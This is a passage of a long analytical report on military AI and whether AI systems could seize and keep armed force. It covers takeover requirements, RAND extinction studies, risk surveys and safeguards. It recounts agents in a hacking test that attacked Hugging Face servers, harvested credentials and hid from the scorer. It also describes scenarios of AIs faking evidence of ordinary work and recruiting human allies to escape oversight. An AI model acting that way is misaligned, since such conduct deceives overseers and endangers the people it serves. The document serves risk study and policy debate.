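If an agent kept pursuing an aim after its task was over, that would be strong evidence for the theory. Researchers could test this by telling an agent halfway through a task that any flag will now pass, no matter how the agent got it. If the agent is only pursuing a passing score, it should submit the flag and stop. If it keeps collecting login details and taking control of servers, it has begun to pursue those things for their own sake or for some purpose beyond the test. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on the model that led the attack, and OpenAI says its own researchers can't either.

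It would also be significant if agents began trying as hard to hide from people as these agents tried to hide from the scorer. OpenAI's investigators found almost no attempts to hide from people, though they relied on an AI system to look for them.

The malfunction view would become more plausible again if such behaviour vanished once tasks were solvable and the limits were clear, even in new situations that the models did not take for tests. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction supports that view, but it is the company's own early result on a single test. Stronger evidence would come from independent experiments on many models, or from a steady trend in which each new model was more likely to stop when it reached something real. The evidence now conflicts: Anthropic's newest model was the most restrained of its three, but OpenAI's especially persistent research model did most of the damage at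 Hugging Face.

Unauthorised conduct by a military system would be the most relevant evidence for the fear of armed machines, but every agent in these incidents was taking a hacking test, in which breaking into computers is the job. If a targeting or planning system got around a commander's veto to complete its mission, and its written reasoning showed that it had understood the veto, Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment would have come true. If the system had misread the order, the incident would be another accident like the Patriot's.

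Somebody would have to read the records to tell these apart. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, including the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives. Wijk and colleagues could examine the agents' reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An armed force would have stronger reasons than OpenAI to keep such records secret.

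## Could AI systems seize armed force and keep it?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over some of the company's servers, but those servers controlled no weapons. To rule people by force, an AI system would need weapons, or influence over the people who command them, and enough machines in the places that matter. Once people stopped cooperating, it would have to get electricity, repairs and ammunition without willing help, and defeat those who fought back.

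A system could meet some of these requirements and still fail. One with weapons and machines but no supplies might do terrible damage for a week and then stop working. At present, keeping armed force looks much harder than seizing it.

### Weapons and the people who command them

AI already has a role in American command. In the war with Iran, Claude suggested targets but could not fire weapons. But a system in that position influences what officers see and in what order, and the Minab strike and the false report about the Chinese ship suggest that busy officers don't always check what they are shown. A misaligned model could therefore gain some influence in a headquarters without having to break in.

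Much less is public about China and Russia. Chinese military writers have discussed "intelligentised" warfare for years, and the state-owned arms maker Norinco has advertised a self-driving military vehicle that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Public information about Russia is mostly about targeting software in drones, such as the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. Neither government publishes enough for outsiders to judge how far its commanders rely on AI.

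Launching nuclear weapons still takes people. For American land-based missiles, officers in two separate underground centres normally have to turn their keys, on a coded order from the President. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this is a political statement that no one can verify from outside. The keys are a good defence against a hacker, but they don't help if the President gives a genuine order because of a false alarm or a convincing lie.

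Most other heavy weapons also need crews to load, fuel and launch them. To use them, an AI system would have to persuade or deceive their commanders, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. Drones are the main exception, because software can replace the pilot.

### What the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed

Anthropic let the American military use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Anthropic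 refused on 26 February.

The next day, the administration barred federal contractors from using Claude, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The day after that, the United States attacked Iran, still using Claude. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. So even a government that had publicly declared a model a security risk used it in a war and didn't require its immediate removal. The Pentagon could surely have moved faster if Claude had been attacking anyone, but it would still have lost a planning tool in the middle of a war. A commander who suspects a system but isn't sure would face the same loss.

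Courts have disagreed about Hegseth's decision to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. On 27 August a judge in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a court of appeals in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and in November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

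The law covers products that someone may "manipulate" so that they stop working properly. The majority reasoned that Anthropic does this openly, and with good intentions, when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

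In the case, the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government use, after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied instead on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates. If Anthropic cannot manipulate deployed copies, an intruder at the company could not simply take over those the military already runs, and would have to corrupt the training or an update. But a model that became misaligned in training would still be misaligned when the military installed it, and its maker could not correct it remotely either.

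Contract terms would not stop a misaligned model, because they limit what officers may ask of it, and a misaligned model may cause harm whether or not anyone has asked it to act. Anthropic justified its limit on weapons by saying that AI is not yet reliable enough for them, which is a concern about malfunction rather than misalignment.

The Pentagon's fear that a model will refuse orders is nearly the opposite of the fear of a machine revolt. A model that refuses an order may cause its users to lose a battle, but it does not gain any weapons by refusing. Some refusals might protect people, as when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. But both fears arise because a company's training largely determines how a model behaves in a headquarters, and the generals who depend on the model cannot learn its aims by reading its code.

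### Enough machines in the right places

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known argument that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems want to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could. He imagines systems that are about as capable as skilled people but have no bodies. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has finished training one could use the same computers to run a great many copies.

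Karnofsky estimates how many copies of an AI system could run by dividing the computing power used to train it by the amount one copy needs for a year. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates, he gets several hundred million copies. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

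Karnofsky's figure depends heavily on how much computing power each copy uses. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so each copy needs more computing power and fewer copies can run. But a thousandth of his figure would still be several hundred thousand skilled planners and hackers. Karnofsky also has to assume that the copies would work together, which the attack on Hugging Face has made easier to believe.

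Karnofsky argues that those copies could act without bodies by recruiting people, operating machines remotely, and paying for what they needed. He also expects companies and armies to have put AI in charge of many cars, robots and drones by then, because it is useful.

An AI trying to seize armed force might also use civilian machines. In the RAND study *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or an enemy that uses one. They count self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots. In their worst cases, a hostile state or a misaligned AGI exploits a flaw that many of these machines share. One example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which would put a million people at direct risk and disrupt a third of US container shipping.

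Civilian robots would be useful to an attacker because they are already in homes, streets and warehouses. Armed forces keep many of their machines in depots until someone takes them out and loads them, which an attacker could not do with a software update.

But most civilian robots would make poor soldiers. As Vermeer and colleagues point out, a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Different manufacturers use different software, so one flaw would rarely give an attacker control of every machine. A robot without a powerful onboard computer could not run a large AI model, so the attacker would have to steer it over a network that people might cut. The danger therefore depends on whether strong, general-purpose robots become common.

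RAND's researchers suggest preventing the dangerous combination before it spreads by building robots for particular jobs, with no more strength or computing power than the job requires. They also suggest allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. This would make it harder to hijack a whole fleet at once, but a robot with a newly discovered flaw would keep it until it was next plugged in.

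The study deliberately leaves out AI-driven robots that an enemy state builds and uses in war. It proposes banning the sale of armed, general-purpose AGI robots to civilians "even if they are allowed for military use cases." These limits are reasonable in a study of hijacked civilian machines, but they mean that the warning about millions of robots does not cover the ones that already have weapons.

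Ukraine's factories make millions of small drones a year. Most fly once and explode, many need a pilot, and some trail a fibre-optic cable that prevents anyone from taking them over by radio. They are concentrated near one front, but Turchin expects governments to spread military robots much more widely, to hunt terrorists and drug traffickers in places such as Afghanistan. If he is right, governments will, for their own reasons, have put armed robots in most of the places where an AI would need them for a takeover.

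### Power, repair and supply

Supply is the requirement present AI systems are furthest from meeting. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and drones need batteries and ammunition. In a 2025 report on whether AI could cause human extinction, RAND concluded that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

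A robot army would also wear out. Suppose an AI system seizes a million drones and loses 5 percent of them every week to breakdowns, accidents and enemy fire. Without replacements, it has about 69,000 left after a year. To keep a million, it needs 50,000 new drones a week, or 2.6 million a year.

| Share lost each week | Drones left after a year, from 1 million | New drones needed each year to keep 1 million |
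| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 593,000 | 520,000 |
| 2% | 350,000 | 1.04 million |
| 5% | 69,000 | 2.6 million |
| 10% | 4,200 | 5.2 million |

Ukraine makes drones at these rates, but with human workers and many imported parts. Some factories elsewhere run with very few people, but mines, ports, power stations and chip plants still need a great many.

Better machines would not fully solve the problem. Turchin suggests that drones with solar cells could recharge themselves, but he thinks they would rest most of the time and cover only about 10 kilometres a day. He also notes that a phone can work for years partly because it has few of the moving parts that a drone needs.

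An AI system could avoid the shortage by not starting an open fight. People would keep supplying it with electricity as long as they thought it was working for them. Cold Takes describes systems that produce fake evidence of ordinary work while they use a company's servers for their own plans, and others that get human allies to rent property for them. The system would then have to become self-sufficient before anyone noticed the deception, or keep people working for it afterwards.

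An AI ruler could try to rely on unwilling workers. Human tyrants have long depended on workers who hated them, and they manage by paying some to watch the others. But an AI that did this would be vulnerable to strikes and sabotage, and it could not kill the people who kept it running.

This vulnerability will shrink as robots take over more repair work. Vermeer and colleagues worry that too few people might be trained to restore basic services after a robot attack, because machines had been doing those jobs. People might then depend on the robots more than the robots depended on them. In *AI 2027*, the AI reaches this point after spending years building factories with government approval.

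### People who fight back

The simplest defence is to bomb the data centres or cut off their electricity. Karnofsky accepts that this could work if everyone realised what was happening, since most servers are in a few areas. In his scenario, the AI systems therefore need a "headquarters" where they can safely run servers and build weapons. It might officially belong to human allies, so the authorities would be slow to recognise it. Later it might be strong enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The scenario is plausible as long as the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

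The world's AI systems might not all be on the same side. Different companies and governments have their own. A takeover would be much harder if these systems remained rivals, and some might help people against the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not protect people if AI systems share goals that conflict with ours and coordinate across companies. The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence of such coordination, because all the agents came from one company. Nobody has yet seen large numbers of rival companies' systems join forces against people.

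People would also have weapons that hackers can't reach, because rifles and most artillery work without a network. More than twenty million people serve in the world's armed forces. They might coordinate badly if they lost their telephones and satellites, but scattered fighters with simple weapons have often held out for years against occupying armies, although those armies did not have a machine to watch every street.

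If an AI tried to seize armed force, people's chances of stopping it would depend partly on the first few hours. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive emergency protocols for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI. Such protocols would help most against an AI that acted too early, but would do little against one that had first persuaded officials it was trustworthy.

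### Control and extinction

RAND has also studied a harder task than taking power. For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They did not ask whether an AI would want to do it. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, summarised the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

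RAND considered three ways an AI might cause nuclear war: a government could include it in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control. A nuclear war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and might rebuild. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland. Vermeer expects the fires to produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

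RAND's researchers could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Several diseases together might kill nearly everyone they reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and to cause extinction the AI would have to find and kill their members after the rest of society had collapsed.

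The third case was deliberately heating the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and RAND concluded that enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. A few hundred million tonnes might be enough, less than the world's annual plastic production. RAND called this a true extinction threat, but it was unclear how AI would play a key part in it. Somebody would have to run a vast industrial programme and hide its purpose.

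According to the report, to succeed in any of these ways, an AI would need to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident, but he does not rule it out. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

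Armed robots are not the main weapon in any of these cases. They matter most in the pandemic case, where they might hunt down isolated survivors and do the physical work that people would otherwise do.

A group that campaigns on existential risk replied that RAND had asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Germans bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. An AI could likewise take control first and kill people later, by any method and over any length of time. The group also objected that a superintelligence need not use one of the three methods RAND considered.

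The reply is right that taking control requires far fewer deaths than causing extinction. Some of RAND's obstacles would also matter less, since an AI that already ruled the world would not need to hide a chemical industry. But the Netherlands surrendered to bombing backed by German troops who were already in the country and supplied from next door. The occupiers then relied on Dutch officials, police and railway workers. The example shows how few people an attacker may have to kill when it already has an army it can supply.

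Even an AI with secure control could not exterminate the people it needed to run its power stations until machines could do that work. Permanent AI rule over a living population would still be an existential catastrophe, so RAND's finding about extinction covers only part of the danger.

### Would armed robots make a takeover easier?

Turchin reports that some people who worry about superintelligence consider autonomous weapons a distraction. A sufficiently intelligent system could persuade people to fight for it or design its own weapons, so banning armed robots would remove only one of its options. Turchin cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky as assuming that a superintelligence could build its own military infrastructure after solving the protein-folding problem (predicting the shape a protein will take).

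Predicting the shapes of proteins has turned out to be easier than building an army. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has done it for many proteins with great accuracy since 2020, and no new kind of arms factory has followed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had a much more capable system in mind, so this does not refute them. But it suggests that an AI may understand how something works long before it has the equipment to make it.

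Turchin makes the opposite argument, that an AI would not have to invent or build anything if an army of robots already existed. A "young" AI, one only modestly more intelligent than people, might have no time to develop new technology and would take over the weapons it found, as Skynet does in *The Terminator*. Even a fairly simple virus might start a massacre if it could make the robots repeatedly find and kill people. Turchin concludes that such a catastrophe could come before superintelligence and even prevent it.

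His virus could leave the difficult work of finding people to the robots' own software, but it would still have to get past the army's security and reach many machines before anyone disconnected them. It also could not plan a government, organise repairs or bargain with survivors. A standing robot army therefore lowers the intelligence needed to kill people much more than the intelligence needed to stay in power.

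| System | Without a robot army | With a robot army it can hack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple malware | Damages computers and infrastructure | Could start a massacre, but not rule |
| Many copies of a human-level AI | Must recruit people or build machines first | Could use force at once, but would soon need supplies |
| Superintelligence | May find or build other means | Saves time |

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different systems. Banning armed robots would probably do little against a superintelligence that could achieve its goals by other means. A ban could help much more against a human-level system, which, without a robot army to seize, would have to spend months or years gathering allies and machines and might be discovered. If human-level systems come before superintelligence, as seems likely, there may be a period when a takeover is possible only if a robot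 army already exists.

A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover remotely piloted drones, which an AI could fly in place of the pilot if it captured the control link. The risk of hijacking depends less on whether the weapons are autonomous than on how many of them a hijacker can reach through one network or update, and whether a person has to do something physical before they can fire. Autonomy adds to the risk mainly by letting armies field more machines than they have pilots for.

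Some precautions would therefore work against hijackers whether or not governments agree on a ban. Armies could store drones without ammunition and give different units separate control systems. Turchin mentions simple restrictions, such as making each drone switch itself off after ten hours or keeping it within a set area. These would have to be built into the hardware, because an intruder could change software settings. Ten hours is longer than most small attack drones can fly, so the time limit would hardly interfere with an army's attacks, but it would make those drones useless for holding a city.

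## How likely analysts think it is, and what they would deal with first

No survey measures how likely AI systems are to turn weapons on people in pursuit of their own goals. Researchers have asked forecasters and AI specialists about broader dangers that would include this one, such as AI causing human extinction by any means. Their estimates range from a fraction of 1 percent to more than 20 percent, and much of that variation comes from differences between the questions.

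### What the surveys measure

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, and 80 experts on dangers such as nuclear war, disease and AI. They made estimates, argued with one another, and could earn money by being persuasive. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the median was about 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest.

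AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish AI research. In September 2026 it released the results of its fourth survey, which respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent.

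The worst outcome in that question is broader than extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reprints the wording from the 2023 round: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline and doesn't specify how this would happen, so a researcher who expects machines to push people out of power gradually and without violence could give the same answer as one who expects a war like the one in *The Terminator*.

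AI Impacts also asked which developments over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents most often chose false information such as deepfakes, at 83 percent. About 70 percent chose dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and about as many chose authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Forty-six percent chose powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio's list of these developments does not include military machines.

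With a 10 percent response rate, the results could easily be biased, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Answers also varied widely around the median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Kauk analyzed the answers of the 1,321 who got this version of the question and found that the middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent.

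Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was also 10 percent. This adds very little evidence, because many of the models were probably trained on the surveys. When he made them pick a cause, 88 percent of the answers were loss of control and 10 percent were "AI race", a category whose examples include armies that develop autonomous weapons.

The newest estimates from people date from May and June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a standing panel's estimates of the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people, within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if by then it matches or surpasses the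 best humans at mental and physical work.

The same panel's most relevant forecast for military machines was the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

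Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a catastrophe. The strike on the school in Minab killed three times as many people, and planners had used AI to draw up the target list. The panel evidently did not think Minab met the threshold, presumably because nobody has shown that AI caused the mistake. If a future military accident kills enough people, there may be years of argument about whether AI caused it.

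*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They rated 24 risks over three rounds and could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. One risk, "weapons and cyberattacks", covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, including with autonomous weapons. Another, "dangerous capabilities", covers systems whose abilities could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure. The experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. For weapons and cyberattacks, their estimate was above 10 percent even if governments and companies take practical precautions.

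These figures are high for a five-year period, but "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or lasting damage to something like democracy, so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Their weapons category also combines drones with malware and engineered diseases, so there is no separate figure for drones.

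| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | The same, rapid progress | 10% |
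| 272 experts, late 2025 (mean) | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar by 2030, from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |

A large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, which came out in February. The report judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, although they were improving at relevant ones such as working autonomously. It gave no probability and found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

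The surveys set a rough ceiling on the probability of a robot revolution that causes human extinction. Suppose an AI expert gives a 3 percent chance of extinction through AI, and thinks an AI that wanted to kill everyone would be more likely to rely mainly on disease than on armed robots. That expert must put the chance of extinction by armed robots below 1.5 percent. The ceiling does not apply to a revolt that kills thousands of people and then fails, because questions about extinction do not cover it.

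### Why forecasters and AI specialists differ

Some of the gap between the two groups in 2022 probably came from who signed up. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the main threats to human survival. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that only experts drawn to unorthodox ideas would spend months debating human extinction with strangers. That is speculation, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat those experts as typical of their fields.

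The groups also begin their estimates differently. A superforecaster typically starts with how often similar events have happened. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, and many predictions of doom have failed, so the estimate starts near zero and only strong evidence raises it. A worried AI specialist tends to start with the argument about goals and shutdown, and the estimate depends on which of its steps might fail. Neither approach is easy to fault in general, though both have weaknesses. Past technologies are a poor guide to a machine that can plan, and arguments that rely on many plausible steps have often been wrong.

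The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people from the two camps to find out why they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20 percent chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Weeks of discussion barely changed either group's view. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm at some point in the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be.

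Very small probabilities are also hard to state. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may write 1 percent on one form and 1 in 10 million on the other. An employee of the institute thought this affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested that, and even a much smaller effect would matter for a figure like 0.38 percent.

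Track records help only a little in judging these forecasts. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions looking up to two years ahead, mostly in politics and economics. In the 2022 tournament they gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, but a person can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

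The 2026 panel suggests that the disagreement is limited to the most extreme outcomes. Superforecasters are slightly more pessimistic than experts about an event that kills fifty people.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to estimating the odds of an AI catastrophe at all. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she argues that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of doom are not. She was responding to people such as Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Khlaaf is right that nobody could check Hubinger's number, and the same is true of the sceptics' 0.12 percent. Researchers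 can, however, check the steps behind the numbers, such as whether AI agents knowingly break rules, and the attack on Hugging Face has settled some of those questions.

### Two opposite charges of distraction

Many people who campaign against autonomous weapons, or who write on the ethics of war, think that talk of a machine revolt does harm, because ministers who spend time on superintelligence have less for the partly autonomous weapons that are already killing people. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar complaint about AI in general, that speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) stress that they are writing about harm from the human use of AI, "not about the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity".

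The fantasy can also do damage by raising the bar for what counts as an autonomous weapon. For years the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon could do that, so Britain could say that it had no autonomous weapons and no plans to get any. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of other governments. Under that definition, a drone that hunts for propane tanks by itself would not count as autonomous, so new rules on autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

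Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the broader charge in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to human survival, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as beneficial. The headlines about survival made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned participants more throughout.

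This is good evidence that people can become more worried about one danger without becoming less worried about another, at least among ordinary people who have just read a headline. It is weaker evidence about time and money, which are limited. A diplomat, for example, can attend only one meeting at a time. The experiments also did not include questions about civilians killed by drones.

In an earlier study, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about films and "killer robots". People who had seen more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and reminding the keenest viewers of those films strengthened their opposition. The first result is only a correlation, since people who already dislike such weapons may be more likely to enjoy such films. Still, if the films have any effect, they seem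 to help the campaigners who complain about them. Kritski and Almeida likewise argue that fear can be useful, and point out that alarm about nuclear and biological weapons helped produce treaties.

Some people who expect superintelligence make the opposite objection. They argue that if superintelligence might kill everyone, a ban on drones would save lives only until that happens, and the few people working on AI safety should not spend their time on it. The Future of Life Institute answered them in a 2020 essay. These critics could also argue that a campaign against autonomous weapons antagonises the armed forces of the United States and China, whose governments would have to agree to any limits on superintelligence.

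How much this matters depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of ending the world by 2100 has a strong reason to work on little else, but someone who puts the chance at 0.12 percent does not, particularly if they think a war between nuclear powers is more likely. The argument can help an individual researcher decide how to spend a career, but it is a poor guide for governments, which can deal with both because they have defence ministries, diplomats and technical agencies.

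Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises philanthropists, takes a position between the two camps. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* describes military AI as a "threat multiplier" that makes other disasters more likely, above all war between great powers and nuclear war. Founders Pledge argues that the largest campaigns concentrate on humanitarian harm and leave these strategic dangers to a few poorly funded researchers. It does not think a formal ban is the most promising remedy, and would rather fund research and confidence-building measures, which are modest arrangements that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. It would start with the few states most likely to use the weapons.

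The United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement of this kind in 1972, which set rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing one another at sea and left both fleets intact. Rival armies could agree on how their drones signal to each other near a border, or on whom to telephone when a drone does something unexpected. Such agreements are well suited to preventing accidental escalation, but they would not protect people whose own government wants to massacre them, and they would do little about a superintelligence. Founders Pledge's recommendation therefore follows largely from its judgement about which danger comes first.

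Other analysts would deal with different dangers first. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* puts biological weapons and cyberattacks first among weapons that AI could improve, and treats autonomous drones and automated command as dangers of the intermediate future. In *AI in military decision-making*, a chapter in a report on global catastrophic risks, Garcia (2025) is mainly concerned with miscalculation and unintended escalation. In the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety, but respondents were almost evenly split on whether development should go faster or slower.

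### What each safeguard would stop

Someone who is unsure which camp is right could look for measures that help against several dangers at once. Four come up often.

| Measure | Malfunction | Hijacking | A ruler's orders | Machine revolt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves each attack | Usually limits it to one bad shot | Helps if approval is a physical act | Slows a massacre | Helps unless the AI deceives the approver |
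| Limits on anti-personnel swarms | Puts fewer people in danger | Leaves fewer weapons to steal | Helps only if the ruler complies | Leaves fewer weapons to seize |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Stops a launch by a faulty machine | Stops a launch by remote control | No help | Helps unless the AI deceives leaders |
| Reliable shutdown | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps if the hijacker cannot block it | No help, since he holds the switch | Helps early on |

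Human approval helps most against ordinary malfunction, provided that the person has time and a second source of information, which the Patriot crew in 2003 lacked. It is a weaker safeguard against mass killing. An operator who spends thirty seconds on each target can approve 120 an hour. Approving 100,000 killings would take about 833 hours, or a little over eight hours for a hundred obedient operators. The attack would still need a hundred people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan, whereas a fully autonomous swarm might need only one.

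The main military objection to approval is that it also needs a radio link. Enemies jam these links, and Ukraine's pilots hit far more often when the drone can finish the attack without one. A rule that a person must choose the target before launch or before the last stretch of the flight would hamper an army much less than a rule that someone must watch until the end. It would also protect civilians less, because a truck may stop beside a school after the pilot has chosen it as the target.

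Limits on swarms that hunt people would remove the cheapest way to carry out the massacre that the Future of Life Institute describes, and would leave fewer weapons for an intruder or a rogue AI to take over. But it is hard to decide which weapons the limits should cover. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks, so a ban on machines that target people might not apply to it. An army could also turn a swarm built to attack vehicles into one that attacks people by changing its software, which inspectors cannot see from outside. A limit on how many armed drones a country keeps ready to launch would be easier to check, but no country at war would accept it. Neither kind of limit would have made a difference in Minab, where the weapons were ordinary cruise missiles.

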